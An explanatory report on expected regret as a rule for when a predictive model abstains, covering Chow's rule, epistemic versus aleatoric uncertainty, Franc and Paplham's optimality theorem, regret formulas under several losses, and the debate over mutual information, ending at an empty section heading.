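# Expected regret as a criterion for abstaining from prediction

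## Background: loss, the best possible predictor and the option to abstain

Expected regret is a criterion for deciding when a predictive model should give no answer. A trained model returns a prediction for any input, including inputs on which it performs badly, and in medicine or engineering a bad prediction can do far more harm than no prediction. Researchers therefore give some models a reject option, which lets the model abstain and leave the input to a person or a slower system. Under the oldest rule, the model abstains when the expected loss of answering is high. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) introduced the regret rule, under which the model abstains when its expected loss is far above that of the best possible predictor.

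### Loss, risk and regret

Suppose a mail filter receives a message x and predicts a label y, the recipient's verdict of "junk" or "wanted". Messages and verdicts follow a joint distribution p(x, y), which is the product of p(x), how often each kind of message arrives, and p(y | x), the probability of each verdict on that kind of message. The verdict probabilities need not be 0 or 1. For example, six in ten recipients may consider a shop's newsletter junk while the other four want it, and nothing in the message shows which group a recipient belongs to.

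A loss function ℓ(ŷ, y) puts a number on the harm of predicting ŷ when the label is y. For the filter, take the 0/1 loss, which is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. The conditional risk of a predictor h at an input x is its average loss over the labels that x might have:

r(x) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)], with y drawn from p(y | x).

Under 0/1 loss, the conditional risk of a prediction is the probability that it is wrong. For the newsletter, the prediction "junk" has a conditional risk of 0.4 and "wanted" has 0.6. The Bayes-optimal predictor, written h⋆, picks the prediction with the lowest conditional risk at every input, so here it picks "junk". Its conditional risk, r⋆(x), is the Bayes risk, and more training data cannot lower it. Nobody can build h⋆ for real mail, because that would require knowing p(y | x) exactly, so it serves as a benchmark.

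A filter learned from a finite training set D may predict a different label from h⋆. If it delivers the newsletter as "wanted", its conditional risk is 0.6, compared with a Bayes risk of 0.4. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) calls this gap of 0.2 the regret, or the realised regret when it is computed under the true distribution. Regret is never negative. Under 0/1 loss, it is zero wherever the learned filter and h⋆ predict the same label, even if the filter's probabilities are poor. A filter that marks the newsletter as junk therefore has zero regret, even though it is wrong four times in ten.

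Once the filter may abstain, we also need to know its coverage, the share of inputs on which it answers. If newsletters make up a fifth of the mail and the filter abstains only on those, its coverage is 0.8. Paplhám and colleagues average risk and regret over the accepted inputs only, so neither figure is very informative without the coverage. For example, a filter that answers only one easy message in a thousand can have a risk close to zero.

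### Chow's rule

The classical rule for abstaining comes from work on machines that read printed characters. When such a machine rejected a character instead of classifying it, the character went to a second scan or manual inspection. C. K. Chow derived an optimal rejection rule in 1957 and analysed it in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970).

Chow's rule needs one number from the user, a rejection cost ε on the same scale as the loss. The predictor answers with h⋆(x) where r⋆(x) ≤ ε and abstains where r⋆(x) > ε. The cost-based model in Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, makes it easy to see why no other rule does better. Let c(x) be the probability that the predictor answers at x. The expected cost is then the average, over all inputs, of

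c(x) r(x) + (1 − c(x)) ε.

1. Whatever c is, replacing h by h⋆ brings r(x) down to its minimum r⋆(x) at every input, so it cannot raise the cost.
2. What remains at each input is a weighted average of r⋆(x) and ε, which is smallest when all the weight sits on the smaller of the two.

Where the two are equal, both choices are equally good. The second step applies to any fixed predictor, not just the optimal h⋆. The best selection rule under a fixed cost compares that predictor's own conditional risk with ε. Franc and colleagues also prove that replacing the cost with a coverage or risk budget leads to the same kind of threshold.

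With ε = 0.2, the filter abstains on the newsletter and answers on a message that 95% of recipients call junk. Under 0/1 loss, the conditional risk of the best answer is one minus the probability of the most likely class, so the rule reduces to abstaining when that probability is below 1 − ε, which is easy to program. Chow stated the rule this way, with losses rescaled to 0 for a correct answer and 1 for an error. With two classes, the top probability is never below one half, so the machine never abstains if the loss for rejection is above one half. Besides requiring an inspection, abstaining gives up the chance of a correct answer, and the filter would have been right about the newsletter six times in ten.

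### The usual substitute, and where it fails

Chow's rule requires p(y | x), which in practice must be estimated from data. The usual approach is a plug-in rule, which treats a fitted model's probabilities as the true ones and applies the threshold to them. A neural network used this way is normally trained with the cross-entropy loss. Its last layer converts class scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. The model abstains when the largest probability is below the threshold. Franc and Paplham describe this rule as a standard baseline, and *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) sets up its reject option in the same way.

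The proof that Chow's rule is optimal assumes the true class probabilities are known. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain estimation errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds may help when the errors differ between classes, but they do not address the more basic problem that a fitted probability does not indicate how much data it is based on.

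A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose the filter uses one feature, the number of links in a message, and that no training message had more than ten. A standard logistic model might give

p(junk | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5 (x − 4))).

The formula gives a junk probability of 0.5 at four links and 0.95 at ten. Then a message with forty links arrives, perhaps a weekly reading list the recipient subscribed to, and the formula gives 0.99999998. No training message resembled this one, and the figure comes entirely from extrapolating a slope fitted to different messages. At any realistic rejection cost, the filter accepts the prediction and discards the reading list.

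Neural networks can also make highly confident predictions far from their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks built from rectified linear units, a common component that outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function, plus a constant, within each. Almost any input, multiplied by a large enough factor, enters a region that it stays in as the factor grows. Under a mild condition on the weights, the gap between the top class score and the others then grows linearly with the factor, so the softmax probability of the top class approaches 1. Hein and colleagues note that a reject option will not detect these inputs.

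The theorem requires an unbounded input space, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. The same paper shows that radial basis function networks avoid the problem, because their scores fade with distance from the training points and the class probabilities become nearly equal far away. Changing the architecture can also help. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that comes to dominate the original ones far from the data.

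Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a small network on images of handwritten digits, with a test error of about 1.7%, and then fed it other images. Its top class probability averaged 91% on random noise and 92% on typeface characters. With a rejection cost of 0.1, Chow's rule accepts predictions with a top class probability of at least 90%, so an input with either of these average scores would pass. Even so, a correctly classified digit outscored a noise image in about 90% of random pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Someone with a collection of strange inputs could therefore tune a workable threshold, but it would no longer be the one that Chow's rule derives from the rejection cost.

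### Two kinds of uncertainty

Uncertainty about the newsletter is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness in the labels, while uncertainty about the reading list is epistemic, meaning that it comes from not knowing the true distribution and would shrink with more data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure of both answers, but a dictionary would settle only the second. The source of the uncertainty may not matter if the model must answer, but it can matter if the model is free to abstain or ask for more data.

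The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on how the problem is set up. If the filter could also read the recipient's past purchases, some of the newsletter's apparent randomness might disappear, but the larger model would need more data to fit. Hüllermeier and Waegeman therefore treat both kinds of uncertainty as relative to the choice of inputs, outputs and model class.

Work on the reject option uses an older pair of terms that matches this distinction only roughly. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) separate novelty rejection, for inputs unlike the training data, from ambiguity rejection, for regions where the model cannot recover the right relationship. They say ambiguity can come from random labels or from a model class too simple to contain the truth, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. Hüllermeier and Waegeman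 class the second cause as epistemic.

### Prior, posterior and predictive distribution

A single fitted model cannot express epistemic uncertainty, because it keeps one candidate distribution and discards the rest. Bayesian learning keeps them all, with weights. Let θ stand for the parameters of a model, so that each θ specifies label probabilities p(y | x, θ). The prior p(θ) holds the weights before any data arrive. After seeing the data D, the learner multiplies each weight by the probability that θ assigned to those data and rescales the results to sum to one:

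p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) p(D | θ).

This is the posterior. Averaging the candidates' label probabilities with the posterior weights gives the posterior predictive distribution:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

If θ were known to be true, the best prediction would be h(x, θ), the Bayes-optimal predictor for that θ. The learner has only the weights, so it makes the prediction H(x, D) that minimises expected loss under the predictive distribution.

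Suppose the filter's posterior has narrowed to two curves, each with weight one half. Both fit the training mail equally well, and both give a message with four links a junk probability of 0.5. The curves diverge beyond ten links. One keeps rising and gives a forty-link message a junk probability of 0.98, while the other falls, as it would if such messages were mostly digests, and gives 0.02. A plug-in rule would use only one of the curves, so it would predict either junk or not junk with 98% confidence. The predictive distribution averages the two curves and gives 0.5.

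The reject option carries over directly. Franc and Paplham define the total uncertainty T(x, D) as the learner's own expected loss at an input:

T(x, D) = E[ℓ(H(x, D), y)], with y drawn from p(y | x, D).

The filter answers where T(x, D) ≤ ε and abstains elsewhere. The argument for Chow's rule also applies with the learner's predictive distribution in place of the true one, so this rule minimises expected cost under that predictive distribution. It also avoids the plug-in rule's fault, because the forty-link message now has a total uncertainty of 0.5 and the filter abstains.

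Because of this averaging, the predictive distribution gives heads a probability of one half both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin we know nothing about, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out, so the total-uncertainty rule has to treat the two coins alike.

A regression example from Franc and Paplham shows how much this can matter. The inputs follow a standard normal distribution. The variance of the noise in the outcome is 0.1 + 0.04(x + 8)², so it is lowest at x = −8, where training inputs practically never fall. The learner knows this formula and fits a straight line to ten examples, under squared loss and with ε = 2. Total uncertainty is the noise variance plus the posterior variance of the line's height at x. The noise variance alone exceeds 2 for every x above about −1.1, so the rule abstains on at least 86% of inputs, including those that the training data cover best. Far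 to the left, the noise variance is low, but ten examples leave the line's height uncertain, so the rule abstains there too.

The mail filter behaves the same way. A four-link message and a forty-link message both have a total uncertainty of 0.5, so with ε = 0.2 the filter abstains on both. For the four-link message, the two curves agree, and even the Bayes-optimal predictor would be wrong half the time. For the forty-link message, the Bayes-optimal predictor would be wrong only 2% of the time, whichever curve is true. The remaining 0.48 of the total uncertainty is expected regret, which Franc and Paplham's rule compares with a separate cost.

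## The rule that abstains on expected regret

Franc and Paplham keep the reject option as it is and change the loss that the rule minimises, so that the rule accepts the four-link message but still rejects the forty-link one.

### The regret-based loss

The new loss compares the model with h(x, θ), the Bayes-optimal predictor for the true parameters θ, on the same input and the same label. Let d stand for the model's decision, which is either a prediction or "reject". With a rejection cost δ, the loss is

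ℓ(d, y) − ℓ(h(x, θ), y) if d is a prediction,

δ if d is "reject".

Only an answer's loss beyond that of h therefore counts against it, and δ is the largest average excess loss the user will accept before preferring no answer.

For a single label, the difference can be negative. Suppose the filter delivers the newsletter as "wanted", while h marks it as "junk". If the recipient considers it junk, the difference is 1 − 0 = 1. If the recipient wants it, the filter is right and h is wrong, so the difference is 0 − 1 = −1. Six in ten recipients consider it junk, so the average is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is the regret computed earlier for this mistake.

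Because θ is unknown, Franc and Paplham average this loss over draws of θ, the training set D and the new pair (x, y). θ is drawn from the prior, and D and (x, y) are drawn from the distribution that θ specifies. The best rule has the lowest average loss. A rule may use x and D in any way, but it cannot use θ or y.

### The theorem and its proof

Franc and Paplham prove that the following rule minimises the average regret-based loss. Answer with H(x, D), the ordinary Bayesian prediction, where E(x, D) ≤ δ, and abstain where E(x, D) > δ. The score in the rule is the expected regret:

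E(x, D) = E[ℓ(H(x, D), y) − ℓ(h(x, θ), y)], with θ and y drawn from p(θ, y | x, D).

The proof resembles the one for Chow's rule.

1. Any rule with a reject option consists of a predictor G(x, D), which has a prediction ready for every input, and a selector S(x, D), which is 1 if the model answers and 0 if it abstains. The average loss of the pair is the average, over θ, D, x and y, of

   S(x, D) [ℓ(G(x, D), y) − ℓ(h(x, θ), y)] + (1 − S(x, D)) δ.

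2. Hold the selector fixed and look for the best predictor. G appears only in the term ℓ(G(x, D), y), and everything else stays the same whichever predictor we choose. Wherever the model answers, the best prediction is thus the one with the lowest expected loss under p(y | x, D), which is H(x, D). Where the model abstains, the prediction has no effect. H is therefore optimal for every selector, and we can put it in place of G before choosing S.

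3. For a given x and D, the selector is a constant, so averaging over θ and y affects only the bracket, which becomes E(x, D). What remains is the average, over x and D, of

   S(x, D) E(x, D) + (1 − S(x, D)) δ.

4. The choice of S at one input has no effect on the cost at any other, so the problem separates input by input. The cost at an input is E(x, D) if the model answers and δ if it abstains, and the smaller of the two wins.

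The theorem holds for any loss ℓ and any kind of model, but it assumes that the prior and the model class describe how the data arise. If they are misspecified, the rule is still optimal under the learner's beliefs, but those beliefs may be wrong. For the calculations below, Franc and Paplham also assume that θ affects only the labels, not how often each input arrives. An unlabelled input then carries no information about θ, so the average in E(x, D) is taken over the usual posterior p(θ | D).

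### Why the subtraction changes only the decision to abstain

A loss based on regret leads to the same predictions as one based on plain error because the subtracted term, ℓ(h(x, θ), y), does not depend on what the model predicts. For the forty-link message, subtracting it lowers both "junk" and "wanted" from 0.5 to 0.48, so their order stays the same. The same holds for any number of candidate predictions.

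The subtraction can make the rule answer where it would otherwise abstain, because it lowers the expected loss of every answer at an input by the same amount but does not change δ, the penalty for abstaining. On the four-link message, the expected loss of 0.5 becomes an expected regret of 0, because the Bayes-optimal predictor also has an expected loss of 0.5. With δ = 0.1, the filter now answers on the four-link message and still abstains on the forty-link one.

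To see how the two rules relate, let A(x, D) be the Bayes risk at x averaged over the posterior, which is the aleatoric part of the total uncertainty. Then E(x, D) = T(x, D) − A(x, D), and the condition for answering, E(x, D) ≤ δ, is the same as

T(x, D) ≤ δ + A(x, D).

The regret rule is thus a total-uncertainty rule whose rejection cost rises with the noise the learner expects at each input. In general, a total-uncertainty rule with a constant rejection cost ε cannot reproduce it. If we also subtracted the Bayes-optimal loss from the cost of abstaining, A(x, D) would cancel from both sides, leaving the total-uncertainty rule with constant cost.

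In the straight-line regression from the previous section, the noise variance is A(x, D), and removing it leaves only the posterior variance of the line's height. That variance is quadratic in x, low among the training inputs and growing without limit on either side. With δ = 1, the rule therefore predicts on one interval around the data and abstains outside it, whereas the total-uncertainty rule abstained even on the best-covered inputs. Noise still has an indirect effect, because the same number of training outcomes determines the line less precisely when they are noisier.

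### Expected regret under three losses

One formula covers all the common cases. Write p_θ for the label probabilities p(y | x, θ) at a fixed input, and p̄ for their posterior average, the predictive distribution p(y | x, D). Let b(p) be the lowest expected loss that any prediction can reach when the label follows p. The Bayesian prediction is the best one for p̄, so the total uncertainty is b(p̄). The aleatoric part is the average of b(p_θ), which gives

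E(x, D) = b(p̄) − E[b(p_θ)], with θ drawn from p(θ | D).

For any fixed prediction, the expected loss is linear in p, and the minimum of linear functions is concave. A concave function of an average is at least as large as the average of the function, so expected regret is never negative. It is zero if the posterior has narrowed to a single distribution, and in some other cases too, depending on the loss.

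Under squared loss, the best prediction is the mean of the label distribution, and b(p) is its variance. Let μ(θ) be the mean label at x under θ. If the model predicts H instead of μ(θ), the noise around μ(θ) contributes equally to both losses and drops out of the difference, which leaves (H − μ(θ))². The Bayesian prediction H is the posterior average of μ(θ), so the average of this square is a variance:

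E(x, D) = Var[μ(θ)], with θ drawn from p(θ | D).

Under 0/1 loss, the best prediction is the most probable label, and b(p) is one minus its probability. The ones cancel, and expected regret is the expected top probability minus the top expected probability:

E(x, D) = E[max p(y | x, θ)] − max p(y | x, D),

where each maximum runs over the labels y. For the forty-link message, this is 0.98 − 0.5, the 0.48 found earlier. If all the candidate distributions have the same most probable label, the two terms are equal and expected regret is zero, however much the probabilities differ.

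Under log loss, the prediction is a whole distribution q, and the loss is −ln q(y), so a label that q considered improbable costs a lot. Log loss is another name for the cross-entropy loss. The best q is the true distribution itself, and b(p) is the entropy of p, which is −Σ p(y) ln p(y). If θ is true, reporting p̄ instead of p_θ costs an extra

KL(p_θ ‖ p̄) = Σ p_θ(y) ln (p_θ(y) / p̄(y)),

the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. Its posterior average is the mutual information between the label and the parameters:

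E(x, D) = E[KL(p_θ ‖ p̄)] = I(y; θ | x, D).

Mutual information is symmetric: it measures how much, on average, knowing θ would reduce the log loss in predicting the label, and how much seeing the label would reduce the learner's uncertainty about θ. For the second reason, researchers have long used it to choose which inputs to label next, a method called Bayesian active learning by disagreement. Mutual information is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits.

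The choice of formula can change the decision. Suppose the filter's two curves give another message junk probabilities of 0.55 and 0.99, with equal weight. Both curves predict "junk", so expected regret under 0/1 loss is zero. Under log loss it is 0.167 nats, because 0.55 and 0.99 are very different forecasts. Under squared loss, with "junk" coded as 1 and "wanted" as 0, it is 0.048. Paplhám and colleagues warn that regrets under different losses have different units, so their sizes cannot be compared.

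### Two groups with the same prediction

A small example without inputs shows the difference between total uncertainty and expected regret. Each case in a group has label 1 with an unknown probability π, and before seeing any labels, the learner considers every value of π between 0 and 1 equally likely. The learner has 1,000 labels for group A, of which 500 are 1, and no labels for group B.

The posterior for group A is a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 501. Its mean is 0.5, and its variance is 0.25/1003, or about 0.00025. The posterior for group B is still the uniform prior, with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083. The learner predicts 0.5 for both groups. Under squared loss, the total uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for both, and the expected regret is the posterior variance. With δ = 0.01, the learner therefore answers for group A and abstains for group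 B.

Under 0/1 loss, the lowest possible expected loss for a known π is min(π, 1 − π). For group B, this averages 0.25 over the uniform distribution, and subtracting it from the total expected loss of 0.5 leaves an expected regret of 0.25. Under log loss, the lowest possible expected loss is the entropy, which averages exactly 0.5 nats for group B. Subtracting this from the total of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, leaves an expected regret of 0.193 nats.

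| Loss | Total uncertainty, both groups | Expected regret, group A | Expected regret, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.25 | 0.00025 | 0.083 |
| 0/1 | 0.5 | 0.013 | 0.25 |
| Log, in nats | 0.693 | 0.0005 | 0.193 |

Expected regret is more than 300 times as large for group B as for group A under squared and log loss, but only about 20 times as large under 0/1 loss. The ratio is smaller under 0/1 loss because group A is on the boundary between the two labels, where a tiny error about π can lead the model to choose the wrong label. The resulting regret grows in proportion to the error, whereas under squared loss it grows with the square of the error. With δ = 0.01, the model would abstain for both groups under 0/1 loss, despite the 1,000 labels.

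New labels can reduce expected regret without changing the prediction or the total uncertainty. If group B received 22 labels, 11 of each kind, the posterior variance would be 0.25/25 = 0.01, just low enough for the model to answer under squared loss with δ = 0.01. The prediction would still be 0.5 and the total uncertainty still 0.25.

Expected regret is an average over the possible values of π, so the realised regret may be quite different. Under squared loss, the prediction of 0.5 for group B has an expected regret of 0.083. Its realised regret is zero if the true π is 0.5, but 0.49², or about 0.24, if the true π is 0.99. The learner cannot tell these cases apart without labels.

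### What was new

Both the gap and its use as a measure of epistemic uncertainty predate 2025. Statisticians call this gap, a predictor's risk minus the Bayes risk, the excess risk. *DEUP* (2021) treated an estimate of the excess risk at an input as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) did the same for classifiers, splitting the probability of error at an input into the Bayes risk and the excess risk.

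The posterior average also had precedents. *Excess risk analysis for epistemic uncertainty with application to variational inference* (2022) defined a "Bayesian excess risk". Under log loss, this is the entropy of the predictive distribution minus the average entropy of the candidates, which is the mutual information derived above. The minimum excess risk of learning theory is expected regret averaged over inputs and training sets.

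Kotelevskii and Panov (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, derived the excess risk for a family of losses on predicted probabilities and included 0/1 loss in their table. Since the true probabilities are unknown, they replaced them with draws from the posterior. Comparing each draw with the predictive distribution gives mutual information under log loss. If the predictive distribution is used as both the truth and the prediction, the excess risk is zero, so the estimate has to account for the spread of the posterior. They tested how well their scores identified misclassified images and images from outside the training distribution.

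Franc and Paplham made excess risk part of an abstention problem and proved that its posterior average is the optimal rejection score. They started with a penalty for answering badly and another for not answering, without choosing a measure of uncertainty beforehand, and derived expected regret as the quantity to threshold. They write that, to their knowledge, nobody had built a reject-option predictor on the variance or entropy measures before. The proof is short once the loss is written down, but the result is useful because it matches each loss with its own score and guarantees that no other function of the input and the training data does better on this objective.

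### The dispute over mutual information

Three years earlier, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) had argued in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that mutual information is a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty. They listed properties that any such measure should have and showed that mutual information violates some of them. One of the listed properties is that the measure is highest when the learner's belief is uniform over all label probabilities, the usual way to represent knowing nothing. Another is that it stays the same when the belief moves along the probability scale without changing its spread.

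Group B shows that mutual information violates the axiom about the uniform belief. The group's mutual information is 0.193 nats, or 0.28 bits, well below the maximum of 1 bit for two labels. A learner reaches the maximum if it gives equal weight to π = 0 and π = 1, which means it knows that all cases in the group have the same label but not which label. Wimmer and colleagues point out that this learner knows more than one with a uniform belief, and that it could learn π exactly from a single label. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

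For the axiom about shifts, they compare a uniform belief between 0.3 and 0.7 with one between 0.45 and 0.85, and report mutual information of 0.04 and 0.08 bits. Exact integration gives 0.039 and 0.043 bits, so this pair violates the axiom only slightly. The violation grows towards the ends of the scale, and a uniform belief of the same width between 0.6 and 1 has a mutual information of 0.068 bits.

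Franc and Paplham reply that mutual information is the optimal score for abstaining under log loss, and that the axioms may describe a notion of uncertainty that does not suit this task. For example, the learner that gives π = 0 and π = 1 equal probability predicts 0.5 and expects a log loss of 0.693 nats. A predictor that knew π would lose nothing, so all of that loss is avoidable. In group B, a predictor that knew π would still lose 0.5 nats on average. If the alternative to answering is to ask someone who knows π, the first learner therefore gains more from asking than the learner in group B, even though it is less ignorant by Wimmer and colleagues' standard.

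The other two losses order these beliefs in the same way. The torn learner has an expected regret of 0.25 under squared loss and 0.5 under 0/1 loss, compared with 0.083 and 0.25 for group B. An axiom that ranks the uniform belief highest therefore conflicts with expected regret under all three losses, and replacing mutual information with variance does not remove the conflict. The axiom is itself open to dispute. In *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, Sale, Bengs and colleagues (2023), two of whom also belong to Wimmer's group, instead require epistemic uncertainty to peak at the equal mix of certainties when no aleatoric uncertainty is left.

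The axiom about shifts raises a different issue, which depends on the choice of loss. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) prove in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* that, for a broad class of losses, the corresponding measure is unchanged by all such shifts only if the loss has a quadratic form. For a narrow belief about a yes/no label with mean μ, mutual information in nats is roughly the variance divided by 2μ(1 − μ), which is twice the variance at μ = 0.5 and about ten times the variance at μ = 0.95. Log loss penalises errors near 0 and 1 more heavily, since a forecast of 1% is far worse than one of 5% if the event then happens. A user who chose log loss for that reason would presumably want the rejection score to reflect the heavier penalty.

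One remedy proposed for mutual information is another case of expected regret. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2023), a separate paper with the same main title, adds up the posterior variances of the individual label probabilities. This sum passes the test about shifts and equals the expected regret under the Brier loss, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 for the true label and 0 for the others.

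Wimmer and colleagues had also claimed that mutual information can fall when a belief spreads out around an unchanged mean. Sale and colleagues show in the same paper that it cannot. In the general formula for expected regret, b(p̄) stays the same because the mean does, and spreading the belief cannot raise the average of b, because b is concave. Expected regret therefore never falls in this situation, whatever the loss.

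Wimmer and colleagues' doubts about splitting uncertainty into two parts are harder to dismiss. For group B, the entropy formulas give 0.72 bits of aleatoric and 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty, although the learner has no data from which to estimate how random the labels are. The true entropy could be anywhere from 0 to 1 bit. T = A + E holds by definition, but A(x, D) is an average over the learner's beliefs, not a measurement of noise. Expected regret depends on those beliefs too, so a poor prior can distort the score as well as the split.

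The reply also justifies mutual information only where log loss is the right measure of harm. For the message with junk probabilities of 0.55 and 0.99, the mutual information is 0.167 nats, so a filter that abstains above 0.1 nats would send the message to a person. But if the filter only sorts mail into two folders, both curves put the message in the same folder, and knowing which curve is true would not prevent any errors.

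## What the rejection cost means

Anyone who deploys a model with a reject option has to choose a rejection cost, the penalty for not answering. This is ε under Chow's rule and the total-uncertainty rule, and δ under the regret rule. The rules compare ε and δ with different quantities, so a sensible value for one is usually a poor value for the other.

### Whole loss and avoidable loss

The total-uncertainty rule compares ε with the model's full expected loss from answering, including the part that no predictor could avoid. The regret rule compares δ with only the avoidable part. On the four-link message, where none of the expected loss is avoidable, the filter abstains under the total-uncertainty rule for any ε below 0.5 but answers under the regret rule for any δ, even zero.

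As training data accumulate and the posterior settles on the true distribution, expected regret shrinks towards zero, so it eventually falls below any positive δ and the model answers. Total uncertainty, however, never falls below the noise. In the straight-line regression, the noise variance at x = 0 is 2.66, so with ε = 2 the model would still abstain there after a million examples.

Both costs are in the units of the loss. Under 0/1 loss the unit is one error, which makes δ easy to set. If a mistake costs $200 and a review costs $10, then δ is 10/200, or 0.05. Under squared loss the unit is the square of the label's unit, so a model that predicts ages in years needs a δ in squared years, and switching to months multiplies it by 144. Under absolute loss, the distance between prediction and label, δ is in years again, but different predictions can have the same expected loss. If half of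 the people who see a photograph guess an age of 28 and half guess 36, every prediction from 28 to 36 has an expected absolute loss of 4 years, so a model that predicts 28 has no regret. If everyone guesses 36, the same prediction has a regret of 8 years.

A δ chosen for one loss therefore does not carry over to another. Suppose Group B from the two-group example starts with no labels and gains equal numbers of each kind, while δ stays at 0.05. The learner begins to answer after 2 labels under squared loss, 8 under log loss and 62 under 0/1 loss.

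### An expert who knows the probabilities

We can interpret the rejection cost δ as the fee charged by an expert who takes over the case when we abstain. The expert knows θ, and so knows the true label probabilities, but does not know the label. The expert gives the Bayes-optimal prediction h(x, θ), which will still be wrong at the rate set by the Bayes risk.

The learner can compare the two options with its own posterior. Answering costs T(x, D), its total uncertainty. Referring the case costs the fee plus the expert's expected loss, δ + A(x, D). Answering is the cheaper option where

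T(x, D) ≤ δ + A(x, D),

which is the regret rule in the rearranged form given earlier.

The regret-based loss that Franc and Paplham minimise supports the same reading. Suppose we add the expert's loss, ℓ(h(x, θ), y), to the regret-based loss for both answering and abstaining. The loss for answering becomes the ordinary loss of the answer, and the loss for abstaining becomes the fee δ plus the expert's loss. The added term is the same whatever the model decides, so it does not change which decision is best. Minimising regret with a rejection cost of δ is therefore the same problem as minimising ordinary loss when the model can defer to such an expert for a fee of δ.

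The cost ε applies to a different fallback, whose total cost is the same for every case, however noisy. A fallback that finds out the actual label has this property. For the shop's newsletter, the filter could ask the recipient, who knows the answer, or an analyst who has studied how recipients treat such mail. The recipient is never wrong, so the only cost is the interruption, ε, and asking may be worthwhile. The analyst would say "junk" and be wrong four times in ten, just as the filter would, so paying the analyst to judge a newsletter wastes money.

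### Expected regret as the value of perfect information

Decision analysts call the most that one should pay for such knowledge the expected value of perfect information. *The Value of Information in War*, an essay that credits Ronald Howard of Stanford with inventing the theory in 1966, illustrates the idea with an umbrella. There is a 10% chance of heavy rain, which would ruin a $500 suit, so going without an umbrella costs $50 on average. An umbrella costs $20, so without a forecast the best plan is to buy one. With a perfect forecast, the suit's owner would buy the umbrella only when heavy rain was coming, at an average cost of $2. The forecast is therefore worth $18, the difference between the $20 and the $2.

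The average waste from buying the umbrella gives the same figure. Buying it turns out to be a mistake on nine days in ten and wastes $20 each time, which averages $18 a day. Decision theory calls this waste opportunity loss, defined as the cost of the chosen action minus the cost of the action that would have been best. *The value of information*, a Linköping University lecture, states that in general the expected value of perfect information equals the expected opportunity loss of the best action available without it. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) covers opportunity loss and the value of information in a single chapter.

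For a predictor, the actions are the possible predictions and the unknown is θ. We write L(ŷ, θ) for the expected loss of predicting ŷ when θ is true.

1. Without knowing θ, the learner picks one prediction for all values of θ. The best it can do is min E[L(ŷ, θ)], where the minimum runs over ŷ and the average over the posterior. This is T(x, D).
2. If it learns θ before predicting, it picks the best prediction for that θ. The average loss is then E[min L(ŷ, θ)], which is A(x, D).
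3. The value of learning θ is the difference, T(x, D) − A(x, D), which is the expected regret E(x, D).

Regret, as this report uses the term, is therefore the same quantity as opportunity loss in decision theory, with θ as the unknown state of the world.

The value of information is different when the unknown is the label. University of Illinois' *Techniques for Engineering Decisions* describes perfect information as the advice of a clairvoyant whose forecasts are always correct. If correct predictions have zero loss, a clairvoyant who announced the label would reduce the loss to zero, so the announcement would be worth all of T(x, D). Under both the total-uncertainty rule and the regret rule, the learner obtains information when it costs less than it is worth. The total-uncertainty rule uses ε as the cost of learning the label, and the regret rule uses δ as the cost of learning θ.

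This valuation covers only one prediction. If the analyst explains what recipients do with long reading lists, the filter can sort the next reading list without help, but expected regret doesn't include that benefit. A user who retrains the model on the expert's answers may want to refer more cases than the regret rule does, and not necessarily those with the highest regret. If an input has a large regret but almost never recurs, retraining on the expert's answer may do little to improve the model's other predictions.

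### The two groups at a price of 0.05

In the two-group example, the learner has 1,000 evenly split labels for group A and none for group B. The table evaluates each decision with a rejection cost of δ = 0.05, measured in squared units, errors or nats depending on the loss.

| Loss | Group | Cost of answering | Cost of referring | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | A | 0.250 | 0.300 | Answer |
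| Squared | B | 0.250 | 0.217 | Refer |
| 0/1 | A | 0.500 | 0.537 | Answer |
| 0/1 | B | 0.500 | 0.300 | Refer |
| Log, in nats | A | 0.693 | 0.743 | Answer |
| Log, in nats | B | 0.693 | 0.550 | Refer |

In the 0/1 rows, the learner expects to make 500 errors on 1,000 cases from group A. An expert who knows π expects to make about 487, and the fees are equivalent to another 50, so referring the cases is worse by the equivalent of 37 errors. On 1,000 cases from group B, the learner again expects 500 errors, while the expert would average 250 over the possible values of π, or the equivalent of 300 with fees.

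No value of ε can separate the groups, because their total uncertainty is the same. Whether this is a fault depends on what happens to the cases the learner declines to predict. If having someone find out a label is as bad as making 0.05 errors, referring 1,000 cases from either group is as bad as making 50 errors. Predicting them would produce 500 errors on average, so the learner should refer them all.

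### When the expert makes mistakes

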